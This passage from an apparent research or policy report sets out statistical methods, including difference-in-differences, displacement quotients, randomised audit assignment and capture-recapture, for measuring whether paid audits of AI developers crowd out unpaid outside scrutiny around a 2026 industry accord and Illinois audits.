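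| Staff moves | The old job, the new job and how long the old one stayed vacant | Employers and public job histories | Names |
| Disclosures by employees | The date, the subject and the type of recipient | Regulators, reporters and developers | Anything that could identify the employee |

The log should include examinations that found nothing. Without them, a drop in findings could mean either that outsiders stopped looking or that the models improved. The log should also record when each test was done, because a count by publication date would treat some work done before an audit as work done after it.

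Each entry should also state separately whether the developer paid a fee and whether it gave inside access, since METR receives inside access but no fee.

Refused requests can help explain a fall in outside findings. If refusals rise at the same time, the developer has probably become more restrictive. If they don't, outsiders have more likely chosen to stop their scrutiny, although some may not make requests because they expect a refusal. The log should therefore count requests as well as decisions.

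Who should keep the log is less clear, but the most workable arrangement is probably for a university to keep it, with a law or a clause in each audit contract obliging developers and auditors to supply their part. The AI Evaluator Forum knows the field well, but its members would be reporting on their own market. A government institute could handle secret material, though the UK's AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill for early access to models. A university or a public statistics office would have less at stake, but neither could force a developer to report refused requests without such a duty. Illinois has time to add one before its first audits in 2028.

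The keeper could compare the auditors' confidential list of problems with the outsiders' list. It would need to publish only how many problems each group found and how many appear on both lists. A count of one employee disclosure at a small developer could identify the employee, so the keeper could publish only a yearly total of those disclosures across all developers.

### Comparing audited and unaudited developers

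The most obvious method is to compare developers that hire auditors with similar developers that don't, before and after the audits begin. Economists call this difference-in-differences. If outsiders' findings go from A₀ to A₁ at the audited developers and from B₀ to B₁ at an equally large group without auditors, the estimated effect of the audits on unpaid scrutiny is

ΔU = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

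The second bracket removes changes that affect everybody, such as a cut in research funding. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had hired an auditor. With several years of earlier data, researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the audits, but they can't check whether the groups would have continued to do so without them.

The assumption could easily fail for AI developers. If criticism leads companies to hire auditors, as in Egorov and Harstad's model, the audits may appear to cause scrutiny that would have happened anyway.

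Outsiders can also move between audited and unaudited developers, so the apparent outcome depends on the comparison. Suppose outsiders report five problems a year at each of eight developers, or 40 in total. Four of the developers then hire auditors, who find two problems a year at each. Outsiders' reports fall to three at each audited developer and rise to six at each of the others, and nothing else changes. The combined count at each audited developer is still five, which looks like displacement. It is also one lower than the count at each unaudited developer, which looks like a net reduction. The total across all eight developers rises from 40 to 44, which looks like addition.

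| Comparison | Apparent loss of outside findings | Crowd-out rate | Apparent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited developers, before and after | 8 | 1 | Displacement |
| Difference-in-differences | 12 | 1.5 | Net reduction |
| All eight developers, before and after | 4 | 0.5 | Addition |

The right answer in this example is addition. The audits found eight problems and led outsiders to report eight fewer at the audited developers but four more elsewhere, so the total rose by four. Difference-in-differences gives the wrong answer because it treats the rise at the unaudited developers as a general trend that the audited ones would have shared. A simple count across all the developers gives the right answer only because the example rules out any other change. With real data, researchers would have to find out where the outsiders went.

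### Following outsiders who move

Research on blood donation shows how much this kind of movement can matter. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and reported a field experiment. Drives that offered donors an incentive collected more blood, and more valuable incentives had a larger effect. But a substantial proportion of the extra donors came from neighbouring drives that offered no incentive. Anyone who studied only the drives with incentives would have overestimated how much the incentives increased the Red Cross's total collection.

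With audits, the movement would probably go the other way, with outsiders leaving the developers that have auditors. *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review that relies heavily on studies of blood donation, warns that people may substitute between times and types of activity as well as places. An academic might likewise drop OpenAI for DeepSeek, switch from tests of deception to tests of election answers, or wait a year to see what the auditor reports. A log that covers every developer and subject would reveal the first two responses, but researchers would have to keep counting for a year or two to distinguish postponed work from abandoned work.

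Criminologists have a formula for a similar problem. When the police protect one area, burglars may go to the next one, and criminologists call this displacement. (Elsewhere in this report the word means that paid work replaces unpaid work.) The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* sets out the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ, which uses crime counts from three areas. R is the area where the police acted, D is a buffer area to which crime might move, and C is a comparison area that neither the police action nor the movement should affect. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after,

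WDQ = (D₁/C₁ − D₀/C₀) / (R₁/C₁ − R₀/C₀)

If crime falls in the protected area, a quotient of −1 means all the prevented crime moved to the buffer area, and a quotient of zero means none did.

For audits, R could be outsiders' findings at audited developers and D their findings at developers they might study instead. C could be findings about something the audits are unlikely to affect, such as hiring software. Suppose the counts are as follows.

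| Outsiders' findings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Audited developers (R) | 40 | 24 |
| Developers outsiders might turn to (D) | 20 | 24 |
| Comparison companies (C) | 50 | 40 |

Findings fell by 16 at the audited developers and rose by only four at the alternatives, but these changes include a general decline. Findings at the comparison companies fell by a fifth, perhaps because public interest faded. The same decline would have left 32 findings at the audited developers and 16 at the alternatives. The audits therefore reduced findings at the audited developers by eight and increased them at the alternatives by the same number. The quotient is (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.8), or −1. Outsiders did as much work in total as they would have done without the audits, but the audited developers received a quarter less of it than they otherwise would have.

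The evidence on whether crime prevention moves crime elsewhere is mixed, although evaluators used to assume that some crime would move. In *The geographical movement of a crime*, Bowers and Johnson (2003) applied the quotient to British schemes against burglary and found that the benefits were more likely to spread to nearby areas than burglars were to move there. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations containing 574 observations, and found that crime moved in 26% of the observations and benefits spread in 27%.

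With audits, a spread would be harmful. If the White House accord reassures people about the whole industry, outsiders may also look less closely at developers that never signed it. The quotient would then be positive, and difference-in-differences would underestimate the loss of scrutiny because the comparison group would have lost some too.

The quotient has no confidence interval, so it can't show whether a result is more than chance. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler, 2018) offers an alternative that has one. It requires a second comparison area, matched to the buffer, and assumes that the counts vary as if crimes were independent random events. If each area averages 100 crimes per period, a scheme has to prevent about 30 before the test gives even weak evidence that it worked, and if the average is 20, it has to prevent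 15.

By those figures, if outsiders report about 20 serious problems a year at each group of AI developers, audits would have to cut that number by three quarters for this test to detect the drop. The test would be useless for whistleblowing, where cases are rarer still. It could work for a broader count that included minor problems, as long as auditors and outsiders recorded them in the same way.

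### Randomising how many systems get an audit

An experiment can measure displacement directly if it varies the amount of auditing between whole groups of systems. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to test whether helping some job seekers in France came at the expense of others. They sorted 235 local labour markets into sets of five similar ones. Within each set, they randomly assigned the markets to have a private agency offer intensive help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible young graduates. They then randomly chose which graduates got the offer.

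The design can detect displacement because it includes areas where nobody was offered the programme. After eight months, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL, graduates who were offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than graduates in the same area who were not. But those who were not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in areas the programme had not reached. Most of the apparent benefit came at the expense of other job seekers, and the advantage had disappeared by 12 months.

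Only about a third of the graduates offered help took it, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who did. For every 1,000 of them, 36 found a long-term job because of the programme, and 48 others missed out on one. That is a crowd-out rate of about 1.3, which would count as net reduction. However, the margin of error was wide enough to include no net effect on jobs, which would be displacement. Comparing graduates only within the same areas would have put the gain at 57 jobs and missed the losses.

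There are too few frontier developers for such an experiment, but it might work with smaller systems. A foundation could select 200 models with public weights and sort them by purpose into 25 groups of eight. It would arrange audits for none, two, four, six or all eight of the models in a group, with five groups at each level, and announce which models had an auditor. To preserve the effect of payment, the developers would have to hire the auditors themselves, and the foundation would reimburse the developers.

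Researchers would compare the average number of outside findings per group of models at each level of auditing. If groups without audits average 40 outside findings and groups with four audits average 30, the audits reduced outside findings by 10. If those four audits found 10 problems, the result is displacement, and if they found five, it is net reduction. Outside findings on the unaudited models in partly audited groups would show whether outsiders had moved to those models or lost interest in them too.

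This would be the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but it would be hard to keep the groups separate. In France, only 17% of the eligible young people who found a job had to move to get it, so the labour markets were fairly separate, but a tester can switch to a model in another group in minutes. The groups would have to follow testers' specialisms, for instance with medical chatbots in one and programming models in another, so that few people could work on both.

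An experiment may also treat too small a part of the market to measure displacement well. Even with 235 markets, Crépon and colleagues could not establish that the harm to other job seekers grew with the share of eligible graduates who got an offer. These graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share with an offer from 25% to 75% changed the treatment of less than a tenth of the market. An AI experiment could have the same problem if the 200 models were a small part of what outsiders test.

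The results might also not carry over to frontier developers, since an audit of ChatGPT makes the news and an audit of a little-known model may reassure nobody. The experiment would be a more reliable measure of how outsiders divide their time than of how the public reacts.

### Estimating how many problems nobody found

The number of problems found doesn't show how many remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate the total number of problems from two lists of findings.

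Suppose auditors find 12 problems in a set of models and outsiders find 30, of which six are on both lists. The outsiders found half of the auditors' problems. If they are equally good at finding everything else, their 30 findings are half of all the problems, so about 60 exist. In general, the estimated total is

N = (auditors' findings × outsiders' findings) / shared findings

Together, the two groups found 36 different problems (12 + 30 − 6), a coverage of 60%. Now suppose the developers double the amount of auditing, and that without this increase outsiders would have carried on as before.

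| | Auditors | Outsiders | Shared | Estimated total | Different problems found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 30 | 6 | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| After: displacement | 24 | 20 | 8 | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| After: net reduction | 24 | 10 | 4 | 60 | 30 | 50% |

In the displacement row, the number of problems that only outsiders found dropped from 24 to 12, which cancels the auditors' gain of 12. A simple count of findings suggests a small addition because it includes duplicates, which are now more common. By that count, outsiders lost 10 findings while auditors gained 12, a crowd-out rate of 0.83. In the net reduction row, the number of problems that only outsiders found dropped from 24 to 6, a loss of 18 against a gain of 12, so the crowd-out rate measured in distinct problems is 1.5.

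#### When outsiders avoid what auditors cover

The estimate of the total assumes that the two groups search independently, but audits may well influence where outsiders look. An academic who knows that an auditor is testing a model for hacking skills has good reason to test something else. Suppose the auditors find 24 problems and outsiders find 20, but only four are shared because outsiders have avoided the audited subjects. The formula then gives 24 × 20 / 4, or 120 problems. The two groups have found 40 between them, so estimated coverage falls from 60% to 33%, even though actual coverage has risen to 67% if there are really 60 problems.

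The formula can also underestimate the number of problems if both groups find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, or if outsiders repeat tests from a published audit. If the two groups share 12 findings, the formula gives only 40 problems. The 32 they have found then appear to be 80% of the total, when they are actually 53%.

The estimates are also uncertain because the overlaps are small. In the first row of the table, eight shared findings instead of six would lower the estimated total to 45, and four would raise it to 90. Somebody also has to decide whether "the model hides its reasoning" and "the model gives false explanations" are the same problem, and a few such decisions could change the answer.

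For a fixed set of models, researchers can avoid much of this by counting the distinct problems found. That count doesn't depend on the estimated total, and it is enough to tell displacement from net reduction if they also know what outsiders would have found without the audits. The total matters when the models change. Finding 30 problems instead of 36 may be no loss if the newer models have only 50 instead of 60, because the share found is still 60%.

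#### Planting known flaws

Researchers could train a model to contain 20 known flaws, so they would not have to estimate the total. They could then recruit outsiders and split them at random into two similar teams. One team would work alone, and the other would work alongside a paid auditor and know roughly what the auditor was testing.

Suppose the team working alone finds 12 of the 20 flaws. If the auditor in the other arm found eight and the team there found seven, with three shared, the combined total would still be 12, which would be displacement. If that team found only four, with two shared, the total would be 10, a net reduction. Researchers could also tell another team that an audit had taken place when none had, to see how much of the change came from reassurance alone, and explain the deception afterwards.

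Researchers could also use the planted flaws to correct capture–recapture estimates. If outsiders find half the planted flaws on subjects that auditors ignore but only a tenth of those on subjects that auditors cover, they are avoiding the audited subjects, and the difference between the two rates shows by how much.

However, planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and testers who know they are in an exercise will probably search for longer than they would in ordinary work. Hiding a flaw in a public product would avoid the second problem, but no responsible developer would release a dangerous flaw. Planting flaws is therefore more useful for controlled tests of how outsiders respond to auditors than for learning whether outsiders will start searching at all.

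#### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

A sudden increase in scrutiny can also reveal how much was hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) studies such an increase, which followed the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal in 2001. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old accounts. Reporters and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also looked for similar fraud at these companies.

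The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. It counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, then

share of fraud normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients

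For example, if fraud came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, ordinary scrutiny must have caught about a third of the fraud. The study's best estimate was 33% (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). Estimates for individual types of misconduct ranged from 29% to 52%.

Dyck and colleagues tested the assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than others, which may seem doubtful given the firm's reputation for bad auditing. They compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more fraudulent. They also compared frauds that came to light between 2004 and 2006, after the extra attention had faded, and found no significant difference. The other assumption, that the extra scrutiny caught all fraud, is almost certainly too strong. If some fraud stayed hidden even under that scrutiny, the true share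 detected in normal times is below a third.

We can't estimate a crowd-out rate from the collapse, because scrutiny by new auditors, reporters and short sellers all increased together. The Enron scandal gave everyone a reason to look harder, so it could have increased reporters' interest even if audits had never discouraged anybody. The increase therefore doesn't show that crowding out had reversed, with outsiders returning once they stopped trusting the auditor.

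If an AI auditor lost its reputation in the same way, researchers could compare its former clients with other developers. With a log of findings, they could go further than Dyck and colleagues and see who found each problem and whether the discredited auditor had examined that subject.

Audits may lead a developer to repair flaws before release, which leaves outsiders less to find even if they work just as hard. Every design here shares this problem. Dyck and colleagues dealt with it by counting only frauds that had started before the extra scrutiny, so companies' later behaviour could not affect the result. An AI study could likewise track findings about models that developers had released before their first audit.

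### Measuring the audits due from December 2026

The six signatories of the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. This gives researchers a deadline, because any baseline has to describe the period before outsiders reacted to those auditors.

| Period | Change in paid audits | What could distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2026 | Very few | Records of hours and refused access are scarce |
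| September to December 2026 | Agreements and pledges, but little completed work | Outsiders already know that auditors are coming; the midterm elections increase testing |
| 2027 | Auditors hired under the accord begin work | No national election in the United States; companies also add internal safety teams and controls |
| 2028 | First compulsory audits in Illinois | A presidential election increases testing again |

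The expected drop in election tests in 2027 could look like crowding out. Their return in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, could hide a real loss of other work. To account for this, researchers could leave election tests out of the count or compare 2028 with 2026 instead of 2027.

#### Missing baselines

Researchers can recover some of the baseline from Reuel and colleagues' dataset and the access terms that Adan and colleagues recorded. Web archives hold old versions of developers' policies, and papers usually describe when their authors ran the tests. Memories of unpaid hours and refused applications fade faster than these records, so a survey of academics and hobbyists in the next few months would be more reliable than the same survey in 2028.

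The baseline should probably end in August 2026, before Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September and the companies signed the accord on 29 September. An outsider who dropped a project in November may have done so in anticipation of the evaluators. If researchers used the autumn as their baseline, they would count that project's absence as normal and underestimate crowding out.

#### Several changes at once

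The accord's internal safety teams and minimum standards for controls are due at about the same time as the auditors. If outsiders find fewer problems in the spring of 2027, better internal work could be the reason. Anthropic's case is especially hard to interpret because it announced its agreements with Accenture, which it pays, and METR, which it doesn't, within a month of each other.

The accord sets no deadline for finishing any audit, so some auditors will probably start months after others. Researchers could then compare a developer whose auditor has started work with signatories whose auditors have not. This would measure the effect of the work itself, because all six had already made the promise. To measure the effect of the promise, researchers would have to compare signatories with companies outside the accord, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

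Researchers could also compare subjects that an audit covers with subjects it doesn't, at the same developer. Suppose an auditor of Google's models covers hacking but not chatbots' effects on children. If the number of outside findings falls by 10 more on hacking than on effects on children, that suggests a response to the audit, since a change in Google's general access rules would affect both. As with comparisons between developers, some of the difference could come from outsiders who moved from hacking to effects on children.

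Companies chose whether to sign the accord, but the Illinois law will require an audit from every large frontier developer it covers. Developers that had avoided auditors until then will have to hire one, so there is less reason to worry that only companies under heavy criticism hire auditors. But the signatories will already have had auditors for a year, so for them 2028 will show the effect of changing the type of audit.

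#### Too few companies

With only six signatories, a single event at one company can hide what happened at the others. Suppose outsiders would normally report 40 findings a year at each company, and audits reduce that to 30 at five of them. At the sixth, a serious security incident raises outside findings to 100. The total rises from 240 to 250, which looks like slight crowding in, even though outside findings fell by a quarter at five of the six companies. Researchers should publish results for each developer and repeat the analysis with each one left out in turn.

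More years and more subjects add less information than they seem to. Six companies followed for 24 months give 144 monthly counts, but those counts still describe only six companies, and a year in which OpenAI is in the news will affect twelve of them together. Interviews could make up for some of this. An academic who stopped testing a model can say whether they stopped because of an auditor, because they lost a grant or because they lost interest, and a few dozen such answers might be more informative than the monthly counts.

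### Results that would show each outcome

Displacement is the hardest outcome to demonstrate because the crowd-out rate must be close to 1. A study that estimates a rate of 1 with an error range of 0.4 to 1.6 has not demonstrated displacement, because its data fit addition and net reduction equally well.

| Outcome | Crowd-out rate, with its margin of error | Different problems found in the same models | Work that outsiders stopped |
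|---|---|---|---|
| Addition through crowding in | Entirely below 0 | More than without the audits | None overall; outsiders do more |
| Addition despite some crowding out | Entirely between 0 and 1 | More than without the audits | Less than the auditors added |
| Displacement | A narrow range around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2 | About the same | Roughly what the auditors took over |
| Net reduction | Entirely above 1 | Fewer than without the audits | More than the auditors took over |

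The last column may give the earliest evidence. If academics stop running hacking tests that an auditor now runs just as well, the loss is consistent with displacement. Net reduction is more likely if they also abandon subjects that no auditor has examined, or if a laboratory closes and all its projects end. A log sorted by subject could show these patterns before there was enough data for a reliable rate.

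Public findings need their own calculation, because audits that stay mostly confidential can raise total findings while lowering public ones.

Researchers should choose and publish their unit, comparison group and dates before the 2027 figures arrive. In the example of the eight developers, someone free to pick the comparison afterwards could have reported any of the three outcomes, and developers, auditors and unpaid evaluators would each prefer one of them.
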